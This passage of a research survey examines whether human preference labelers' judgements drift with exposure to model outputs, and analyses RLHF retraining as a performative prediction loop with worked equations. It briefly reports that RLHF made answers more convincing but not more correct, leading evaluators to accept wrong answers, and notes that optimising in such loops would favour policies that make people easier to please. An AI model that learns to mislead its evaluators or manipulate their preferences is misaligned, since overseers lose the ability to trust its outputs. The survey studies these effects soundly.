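Drift has to be distinguished from the changes that occur when people repeat any judgement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes in a task without model outputs. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

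Some of this was probably a change in how participants weighed the facts. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often two sessions' models agreed on new cases. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. With only 60 choices per model, sampling noise would also lower agreement, but there is no obvious reason for that effect to grow with the time between sessions. Some participants seemed to base their decisions on fewer facts as the sessions went on.

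Labelers who make hundreds of comparisons might simplify how they judge in the same way whatever the model writes. A developer who only compared the weight labelers gave each criterion in January and June could then mistake the effect of repetition for an effect of the new model's outputs.

Judgements of chatbot answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, even participants who had first called one response "much better" preferred it again only 74% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because moving to "about the same" counted as a change.

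*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is the most direct test of how much weight people give to different qualities when they judge an idea. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University scored six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10. They did this again a median of 23 days later. Most of the AI ideas were different the second time, but the human-written idea was the same, and the participants did not know that it would return.

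Despite its title, the paper provides little evidence of a general drift. The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Individual scores moved a great deal, and one person's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points to exceed the expected noise. The researchers estimated the weights by predicting overall scores from the scores for the eight qualities, and none of the weights changed significantly between the two dates.

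That result is some evidence against rapid drift in standards, but the test was very unlikely to detect much. Participants had rated only a handful of AI ideas by the time they returned, and there was no comparison group that saw none. The analysis also estimated average weights, so if some researchers came to value originality more and others less, those changes could have cancelled out.

Zhang and colleagues then showed how a change in ratings could mislead a developer. After the first wave, they tuned an automatic evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second wave. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score for the human idea, which was the same in both waves, rose by 0.44. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea left −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain disappeared,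 but the interval is too wide to show that, since it still contains the original gain of 0.29. Even so, without the repeated idea, nobody would have had a reason to doubt the improvement.

The ratings here became more lenient, if they changed at all, while Arena's voters became harsher. Both might be explained by what people had seen before. Participants rated the human-written ideas well above the AI ones, so the repeated idea may have looked better after several weaker ones. Arena's voters may have been comparing old models with stronger ones they remembered. This is a guess, as neither study measured what people were comparing against.

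Inconsistency can also push a group's average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues examined data in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

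Nobody in that analysis changed their standard. But if a data vendor dismissed its least consistent workers between two rounds, many more prompts could be labeled harmful in the second round, and the developer might conclude that labelers had grown more cautious. Some of the 13-point gap may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

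### What labelers expect and what they look for

A labeler's choice between two responses may depend partly on what she thinks the model can do, and that belief could change as models improve. For example, a self-driving car might either overtake a slower car or stay behind it. If overtaking saves time worth 1 point and a crash loses 20, a labeler who expects overtaking to cause a crash one time in ten will want the car to stay back, because the expected loss is 2 points. If she comes to expect a crash one time in fifty, the expected loss falls to 0.4 points and she will prefer overtaking, even though she values time and safety as much as before.

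Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences. They compared three groups of 46 people. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

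The result is fragile because attention checks and other filters removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might change people's confidence as well as their preferences, in which case the confidence filter would have selected different kinds of answers from each group. The videos also differed from each other much more than two successive versions of a chatbot are likely to.

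Something similar could still happen with text. A labeler who thinks a model invents facts may prefer its hedged answers, then prefer its direct ones once she trusts it. Researchers could separate this from standard drift by telling all labelers how often the model is right and checking whether the difference between the groups remains. Dandekar and colleagues suggest also showing labelers the latest policy's behaviour between rounds, so that their beliefs keep up with it. That might make the labels more useful, but it would also make the policy's influence on its labelers a deliberate part of training.

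Labelers' judgments also depend on what they are paying attention to. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators scored only the overall quality of responses, while another also checked for a list of specific errors. The second group's overall scores correlated more strongly with each of the listed errors. Statistically, this looks like a change in the weight annotators give each error, but it was caused by the task rather than by exposure to a better or worse model. Model outputs could presumably direct attention in the same way. After reading a batch full of invented references, a labeler may keep looking for them in the next batch and catch one she would otherwise have missed.

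### Experiments in which exposure did change judgement

Psychologists have shown that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed participants a thousand dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, participants began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. They did this even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. Participants also widened what they counted as a threatening face or an unethical research proposal when those became rare.

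If serious mistakes become rare in a model's answers, labelers might likewise start to treat minor ones as serious. The harsher votes on Arena would fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it there. The shift would affect comparisons less consistently than single judgements, because a broader definition of a mistake changes a labeler's choice only if it counts against only one of the two answers.

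In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine practitioners used a tool that helped them turn their grades of language-model outputs into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The researchers called this *criteria drift*. Among these studies, it is the closest match to standard drift because the outputs prompted people to change their criteria.

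However, the study had nine participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common or lasting such changes are. The practitioners were also working out what they wanted from a new task, and some of the criteria they added may have been wishes they hadn't yet put into words. Paid labelers probably go through something similar in their first weeks, while the buyer is still adjusting the guidelines. It is unknown whether this continues after thousands of comparisons.

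The fullest demonstration of a loop between people and a model comes from a study of perception, Glickman and Sharot's (2025) *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked happier or sadder on average, and chose "sadder" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this slight bias, choosing "sadder" about 65% of the time. New participants chose "sadder" about 50% of the time at first, and about 56% once they saw the network's answers.

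In this study, bias passed from people to a model and then to other people, with a measurement at every step. However, the participants saw the network's answer to the same question they had to answer. In ordinary preference training, labelers read two responses without being told which is better, so the finding applies more readily to labeling in which another model suggests a choice or points out flaws.

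A model's advice can enter the next model's training data. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) had 1,408 participants solve packing puzzles with machine-learning suggestions of varying quality. People often improved on the suggestions, but by less than they could have by using them well. A developer who trained on their solutions would get labels that depended partly on the previous model. The puzzles have correct answers, so participants had no reason to change their idea of a good solution, and the study measures how advice affects performance.

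Models can also change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and they argued for that side more often and agreed with it more in a survey afterwards. A labeler influenced like this might judge two answers about social media differently, but there is no particular reason to expect them to choose differently between two explanations of why the sky is blue.

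*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies preference change only in theory and simulation, but its introduction cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) as evidence that writing with a language model alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. If such text becomes the norm, readers may come to expect it. This possible change in what people prefer to read is the one that matters for labelers, and it remains untested.

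### Errors that need no change of standard

In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct.

These people made errors because the answers had changed. Someone who had never read a model output could have made the same errors, so the effect does not depend on earlier exposure. Standard drift would instead mean that people with more exposure judge the same answers differently.

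The later evidence from Arena is closer to that arrangement, and there people became less accepting. The two findings are compatible; a policy's new answers can become harder to fault while people become less accepting of its old ones. This combination is awkward for training, because stricter labelers are not necessarily better at catching the errors that training has made hard to spot in the latest policy's answers.

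### What kind of change each study found

The table groups the studies by what changed in people's judgements. It leaves out ordinary inconsistency, which affects all of them.

| What changed | Evidence from people | Role of model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness, or how closely people look for faults | Chen and colleagues: more rejections of unchanged models | Plausible cause, but exposure not measured |
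| The boundary of a category | Levari and colleagues: more dots called blue | None; colours, faces and proposals |
| Weights or criteria | Shankar and colleagues: criteria revised during grading | Prompted the changes, but no comparison group |
| Weights or criteria | Zhang and colleagues: no significant change in about three weeks | Light exposure, no unexposed group |
| Weights or criteria | Keswani and colleagues: some people's choices followed different rules over time | None |
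| Beliefs about the system | Dandekar and colleagues: more caution after a crash than after good driving | Videos of the system, small effect |
| Perceptions or opinions | Glickman and Sharot; Jakesch and colleagues | Demonstrated cause, but outside preference labeling |
| Attention | *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*: listed errors counted for more | None; the task differed |
| Who is judging | Ghafouri and colleagues: verdicts flipped when some annotators were removed | None |
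| Ability to spot errors | Wen and colleagues: more wrong answers accepted | Demonstrated cause, but no change of standard |

The best-supported change in how people judge chatbots is in how strict they are, which largely cancels out when they compare responses. A change in how much weight people give to different qualities would alter those comparisons, but the evidence for it comes mainly from nine practitioners who were still deciding what they wanted. The only formal test involved a few AI-generated ideas and a gap of about three weeks, so it is weak evidence about labelers who spend months reading one company's models.

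## What performative prediction says about retraining on data the model has changed

Nobody has shown whether months of reading one model's answers change how labelers weigh the qualities of an answer, but it is still possible to work out where repeated training would lead if they did. The theory for this grew out of the study of forecasts that people act on. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such loops, gives two medical examples. A forecast that a patient will return to hospital can be self-negating, because staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. A forecast of death can be self-fulfilling, because doctors may withdraw treatment that would have saved the patient.

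### How retraining can settle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the world's reaction with a *distribution map* $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. In preference training, $\theta$ could stand for the reward model. Developers train a policy against it, labelers read that policy's responses, and their next comparisons come from $D(\theta)$. Retraining fits the next model to those data:

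$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if $G(\theta)=\theta$, so that retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining leads there depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
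- The strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Moving a distance of 1 away from the best fit raises the slope by at least $\gamma$.
- The smoothness $M$ limits how fast that slope can change when the model or a data point changes.

Take two models a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so at any given point the slope of the average loss differs by at most $M\varepsilon$ between the two datasets. At the best fit to one dataset the slope is zero, which means that on the other dataset it is at most $M\varepsilon$. Since the slope grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from the best fit, the two best fits are at most $M\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart:

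$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon M}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/M$, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed proportion, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Reducing the distance to that stable model by a factor of 100 takes at most 7 rounds when $\varepsilon M/\gamma$ is 0.5, and at most 44 when it is 0.9.

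The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ covers every kind of change in the data. If a new policy changes only which responses labelers compare, $\varepsilon$ is positive even though the labelers have not changed.

### When the influence is too strong

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in the model's parameter, retraining can make the parameter jump between the two ends of its allowed range forever, however weakly the model influences the data.

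Some distribution maps have no stable model. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, it can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-hard even when $\varepsilon M/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of fixed-point problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

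Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by deploying a random choice among all the successive models of an algorithm instead of a single model. The algorithm must be *no-regret*, meaning that its average loss over time ends up almost as low as that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Each round's data came from that round's model, so the mixture is nearly the best response to the data it produces. Sampling noise averages out, and the argument needs no assumption about how people respond. In the example above, a model that predicts the average of all past outcomes gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching one half.

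This guarantee is broad because it is weak. No fixed model would have had a clearly lower loss on the data the mixture produced, but another model might have produced better data. Most known no-regret guarantees also require convex losses, which large neural networks don't have.

The problem is more complicated when labelers use several companies' chatbots. Farina and Perdomo describe earlier work that guaranteed convergence for several developers only if the squares of their ratios $\varepsilon M/\gamma$ add up to less than 1. If each ratio is 0.5, that guarantee covers at most three developers. A mixture of no-regret models is stable for any number of developers.

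### Stable models and optimal models

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of all when each model faces the data that it would itself produce. It need not be stable. Suppose a website publishes a forecast $\theta$ of a film's rating. Viewers partly follow the forecast, so ratings average $1+0.5\theta$. A higher forecast also draws a more mixed audience, so the variance of the ratings is $0.5\theta$. The expected squared error is then

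$$(1-0.5\,\theta)^2 + 0.5\,\theta.$$

The stable forecast is 2, because ratings then average 2, and its expected error is 1. The optimal forecast is 1, with an expected error of 0.75. Ratings then average 1.5, so the forecast is half a point too low on average, and retraining would raise it. The optimal forecast has a lower error despite this bias because it attracts people whose ratings are easier to predict, not because it makes the film better or the viewers happier.

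If the influence is weak, the two models must be close together. Call the distance between them $d$. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. Switching to its own data can lower its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with a data point. The optimal model can only come out ahead if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which gives Perdomo and colleagues' bound:

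$$d \;\le\; \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

When a model strongly influences its data, the bound allows a large distance between the stable solution and the optimal one. Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest loss of any model, when each is measured on the data that results from deploying it.

Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data its deployment produced and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, they have to compare it with every alternative on the data each would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) make this search more efficient in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*. A deployment yields a whole dataset, which developers can use to calculate any other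 model's loss. But it doesn't reveal the data that the other model would have produced, so some deployments have to be experiments on people.

### A fixed signal and the model's own echo

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows strong influence but assumes a particular form for it. The average label for a response $x$ is

$$s(x) + k\,f_t(x),$$

where $s$ is a signal that does not depend on the model, $f_t(x)$ is the deployed model's own prediction, and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. His example is a video platform that displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, which raises the actual watch time.

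Retraining with squared error and a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions means choosing, for each response, the number $a$ that minimises $(a - s - k f_t)^2 + \delta a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + k f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

How often each response appears makes no difference, for the same reason that the mixture of comparisons did not affect an ideal reward model. So $k$ measures only changes in how people label a given response.

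Without a penalty, the stable prediction is $s/(1-k)$, and each round multiplies the distance from it by $k$. For a signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0, the next five rounds are:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 4.10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 8.13 | 13.19 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −1.63 | 3.44 | ever wider swings |

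At $k=0.9$, the loop magnifies the signal tenfold. The final model predicts a label of 10 and the observed label is 10, so its accuracy looks perfect, although nine of those ten points come from the model's own effect on the data. Stability therefore shows that a model fits its data, but it doesn't prove that the model is good.

At $k=1.5$ the predictions grow without limit unless the penalty exceeds 0.5. With $\delta=0.5$ they rise by two thirds of a point per round, while with $\delta=1$ they settle at 2. The formula $s/(1-k)$ gives −2, and a model that predicted this value would be consistent with itself, since its labels would average $1-3=-2$. But any small deviation would grow, and the model would rank responses in the reverse order of their signals, so the penalised model is the useful one when positive feedback is strong.

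If only the order of the predictions matters, developers can instead rescale them to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions' direction then approaches the signal's from almost any start, however strong the uniform positive feedback. Suppose clicks reflect item quality with a weight of 0.1 and the platform's ranking with a weight of 0.9. If the model's predictions start out unrelated to quality, at a right angle to it, they are within 39 degrees of it after ten rounds and within 12 degrees after 22.

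Keeping old data also changes the path. If developers fit each model to the labels from all rounds so far, the prediction at $k=0.9$ is 2.6 after ten rounds, compared with 6.5 if they use only the latest labels. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as $t^{-(1-k)}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. At $k=-1.5$, pooling the labels stops the swings, and the prediction soon approaches 0.4. Keeping old comparisons, which helps a reward model correct its errors, would also slow an echo, but it would slow the response to a welcome change in taste just as much.

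Hardt also applies the argument to text. If a share $\eta$ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed human source, each round multiplies the gap between model and source by $\eta$. The gap can't grow, because the two shares add up to one. This result assumes unlimited text, and a finite sample can miss rare phrases.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

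Three successive models are enough to reveal $k$. Subtracting one round's update from the next gives

$$f_{t+2}-f_{t+1} = \frac{k}{1+\delta}\,\big(f_{t+1}-f_t\big).$$

In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.9. With no penalty, the ratio of the second rise to the first is $k$. We can then calculate the signal from $f_{t+1}-kf_t$, and so we can calculate the eventual value of 10 after two rounds of retraining.

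The method fails when the signal or the feedback changes over time. Suppose the model has no influence, but new guidelines gradually raise the value that labelers put on citations from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75. Successive models learn these values, which rise by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so the formula gives $k=0.5$. Labeler practice, labeler turnover and outside events could mislead a developer in the same way.

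Noise causes a less obvious error. If three models differ only by independent random training errors, the formula gives about −0.5 when applied to many responses, because the middle model's error raises one difference and lowers the other. This negative value looks like a self-negating loop. The estimate is therefore least reliable once training has nearly settled, when most of the remaining differences are noise.

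### What the feedback would do to labelers' preferences

For labelers, $f$ is the reward model's score for a response and $s+kf$ is the value they come to place on it. Training favours high-scoring responses, so labelers see more of them, and if $k$ is positive, familiarity makes those responses more appealing.

If $k$ is the same for every response, the ranking stays the same but the gaps grow. Suppose labelers value one response 0.2 points above another before any exposure to the model's outputs, and so choose it 55% of the time. At $k=0.9$, the gap becomes 2 points and they choose it 88% of the time. With $\kappa=1$ and an even reference policy, the best policy's odds of giving that response over the other rise from 1.2:1 to 7.4:1. Labelers who had never read the model's outputs would still split 55 to 45, so the policy would serve a large minority worse than before.

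If $k$ differs between responses, the order itself can change. Let response A have a signal of 0.5 and feedback of 0.2, and response B a signal of 0.4 and feedback of 0.5. Their stable scores are

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.2}\approx 0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4}{1-0.5} = 0.80.$$

Starting from zero, A leads by 0.5 to 0.4 after one round, they tie at 0.6 after two, and B leads by 0.70 to 0.62 after three because people get used to B more easily. A developer would therefore train the policy to favor A if they stopped after one round, but B if they continued to a third.

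If raters got bored with a feature as they saw it more often, $k$ would be negative. Suppose a joke at the start of an answer is worth 0.9 when it is new, with $k = -0.9$, while a plain opening is always worth 0.5. The joke's score goes 0.9, 0.09, 0.82, 0.16, and settles at 0.47, just below the plain opening. Until then, the policy would keep adopting and dropping the joke.

Rising demands may instead lower the ratings of all responses equally. If labelers subtract half a point for every point the model's usual quality has improved, a one-point improvement raises their ratings by only half a point. Developers who rely on thumbs-up rates would underestimate their progress. Comparisons between responses would be unaffected, because each response is marked down by the same amount. The harsher votes on Chatbot Arena could be an example of rising demands.

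### How well the assumptions fit preference training

In Hardt's model the label responds directly to the prediction. Labelers ordinarily see two texts and no scores, so a score can affect them only through what the policy writes. Suppose each response gains up to 0.5 points in proportion to how often the policy gives it, and that A starts 0.1 points ahead of B. With an even reference policy, the difference $d$ between their scores follows

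$$d_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.5\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{d_t}{2\kappa}\Big),$$

where the hyperbolic tangent is the policy's probability for A minus its probability for B. Near an even split this acts like Hardt's model with $k = 0.25/\kappa$. The labelers are the same throughout, but the feedback is 0.25 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.5 at $\kappa=0.1$. The KL penalty therefore helps to determine how strong the loop is.

The influence is also bounded, because a response can appear at most 100% of the time. At $\kappa=0.1$, the scores settle at one of two stable outcomes, depending on the starting policy. From an even start, A ends 0.60 points ahead. If the policy already gives B 90% of the time, B ends 0.38 points ahead, although labelers without exposure would prefer A. At $\kappa=1$, A ends ahead from every start. So even uniform influence can preserve the wrong ranking, which Hardt's linear model would not predict.

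Labels can also depend on how developers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces that change the preferences people state but are meant to leave what they value unchanged. If developers showed labelers the reward model's scores, $k$ could be large from the first day even if the labelers' standard stayed the same.

Hardt's result requires every response to keep a positive chance of appearing in the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows what can happen when this condition fails. In its example, adapted to loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender learns this only about applicants it accepts. Its initial model accepts only one type of applicant, 10% of the total. They all repay, and retraining pushes the model as far as it can go in favour of that type and against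 the other 90%. This happens even though no applicant changes their behaviour in response to the model. Responses that a reward model badly underrates are in a similar position to the rejected applicants, because people may never see them to rate them.

**Comparisons instead of numerical labels.** Hardt shows that logistic loss leads to the same update as squared error if the model shifts the log odds of a label by $k$ times its own score. For the Bradley-Terry model, uniform feedback gives $d_{t+1}=(s_A-s_B)+k\,d_t$ for the score difference between two responses. The penalty threshold of 0.5, however, applies only to squared error. Under logistic loss, any positive penalty on the squared score difference keeps that difference finite, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

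The reversal between A and B is more fragile. The update multiplies each score by a different $k$, so the reversal depends on where the scale's zero is, and comparisons leave that arbitrary. If developers centre the two scores around zero, the update becomes $d_{t+1}=0.1+0.35\,d_t$, and A stays ahead by 0.15. Shifting both scores by a constant changes neither the policy nor the text that labelers read, so it cannot affect their taste. The reversal therefore makes sense for ratings with a meaningful zero, or when people respond to something like frequency, but it does not apply to every reward model whose responses differ in $k$.

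The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which rules out ordinary neural networks. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) assume instead that the data respond to a model's predictions, and they require strong convexity only in those predictions. This suits preference training better, since labelers never see parameters. Their result also requires that the data distributions of different models cover the same cases, and if the class of functions is not itself convex, retraining is guaranteed only to get close to a stable model. Logistic loss meets the convexity condition only while scores stay bounded. At a win probability of 99%, its curvature is about 1/25 of what it is at 50%.

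**Effects that build up.** The original theory treats people as if each model were the first they had met. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next data distribution depend on the previous one as well. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{M}{\gamma}\Big) < 1.$$

For squared loss, where $M=\gamma$, the tolerable sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.5. Suppose the next outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the model's prediction. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 2.5. If the next outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous outcome, each retraining moves the prediction 1.2 times as far as the one before, and the process diverges. The prediction's immediate effect on the outcome is 0.6 times its size in both cases, but when outcomes also depend on previous outcomes, a constant prediction eventually moves the outcome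 by 1.5 times its size.

Slow adaptation is less dangerous if past effects fade instead of adding up. Suppose labelers move only a tenth of the way each round towards the value they would reach with full exposure. At $k=0.9$, training still ends at ten times the signal, but halving the distance to that end point takes 69 rounds instead of 7. A one-round study would show a tenth of the full effect. The three-model method would give 0.99 for $k$ because it cannot distinguish a strong influence from a slow one, but its estimate of the end point would still be correct.

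Brown and colleagues also simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned of a new model at different times. Retraining every round reached stability sooner than waiting for all the groups to catch up, but waiting needed fewer retrainings when applicants were moderately sensitive to the model. Waiting might therefore be cheaper for developers who pay for every batch of comparisons. The paper's guarantees assume that people respond according to a fixed rule. Brown and colleagues caution that there is no clear way to verify this in practice, let alone to determine how sensitive people are.

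### When the deployed model is a policy

Performative prediction has to be extended to cover policies, which act instead of predicting. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the deployed policy change both the rewards and how one situation leads to another. A policy is stable if it gets the most reward possible in the environment it has created, and optimal if no other policy would get more reward in the environment that other policy would create.

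Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the rewards are $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. One could think of $a$ as a plain answer and $b$ as a polished one that people enjoy more when they have recently seen plain ones. The plain answer never earns more, so retraining drops it, and the stable policy always gives the polished answer for a reward of one half. The average reward, however, is

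$$\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta - 2\varepsilon\theta^2,$$

which is highest when a quarter of the answers are plain. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, that policy earns 0.525. Ordinary retraining cannot find it, because in every round the plain answers look like the ones to remove.

Mandal and colleagues add a penalty on the squared frequencies of actions, which favours variety. In a one-step version of the example, a penalty weight of $2\varepsilon$ makes retraining settle on giving plain answers one third of the time, with a reward of 0.522. The penalty stabilises training. It also recovers most of the lost reward, but only because variety is valuable in this example.

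Their general theorem guarantees convergence when the penalty is strong enough, but the required penalty can be so strong that it would far outweigh the rewards. With a single situation, a sensitivity of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9 (each later reward counts 90% as much as the one before it), the penalty's weight has to exceed 2,400 for the guarantee to hold. Much weaker penalties may also be enough for convergence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for the very weak penalties that some developers use.

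Later work extends the model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that also depend on their own past, as in the work of Brown and colleagues. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the optimal policy, whereas it notes that earlier methods aimed only for stable ones. With human labelers, this search would favor a policy that made people easier to please, because that policy would get more reward in the environment it created.

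### Predictions that developers could check

Developers who keep a frozen set of pairs could look for several of these patterns across rounds:

| Observation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Gaps between responses widen by ever smaller steps, with the order unchanged | Positive feedback, similar across responses |
| Preferences move back and forth between rounds | Negative feedback, or training noise |
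| Estimated $k$ rises when developers lower $\kappa$ | Labelers respond to how often they see a response |
| Labels keep changing while the policy stays the same | Effects build up or arrive late |
| Different starting policies lead to lasting differences in preference | More than one stable outcome |

Each pattern could have other causes, so a randomised comparison would be stronger evidence. Two groups of similar labelers could each read outputs from a different policy, with the two policies trained against reward models whose scores for one style differ by one point. If the groups' own valuations of that style then differ by 0.2 points on the frozen pairs, $k$ is about 0.2 for that period of exposure. The study would have to be large, because a difference of 0.2 points turns an even split into 55 to 45, and detecting that reliably takes nearly 1,600 independent judgements per group.

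A precise estimate of $k$ would not show whether the stable policy is good. Once a reward model has settled, it will predict its own labelers well whether $k$ is 0 or 0.9. To tell how much of that agreement comes from the language model's influence on the labelers, developers would have to give the same pairs to people who have not been reading its answers.

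## What happens when preferences and outputs change together

Performative prediction represents people's reactions with a single distribution map. A more detailed analysis tracks both the language model's outputs and people's preferences from round to round. Most studies of this kind assume a simpler form of training than RLHF. People pick their favourite among several outputs, and developers fine-tune the next model to imitate the picks, without fitting a reward model or using the rejected outputs.

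### Selection when preferences stay fixed

The starting point is *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024). Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset that later models can learn from.

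Suppose a person sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The next model then produces

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(1 + e^{r(x_1)-r(x)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})-r(x)}\Big)^{-1}\right],$$

where the average runs over the $K-1$ rivals that the current model happens to generate. The factor $H_t$ is how much more common selection makes an output. Take two equally common outputs whose scores differ by 1. In one round the better one rises from 50% to 62% if people choose between two candidates, and to 73% if they choose among very many.

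With very many candidates, $H_t$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, so $t$ rounds multiply each output's original probability by $e^{t\,r(x)}$, up to a constant. The resulting distribution is also the best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\kappa = 1/t$. Imitating selected outputs therefore optimises for people's preferences much as RLHF does. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round, and rises faster when the outputs differ more in quality, until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions.

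Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly retrained an image model first trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated selector favoured images that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever their class. The classes' shares of the generated images still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of each round's training data, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the classifier's average confidence still rose before levelling off.

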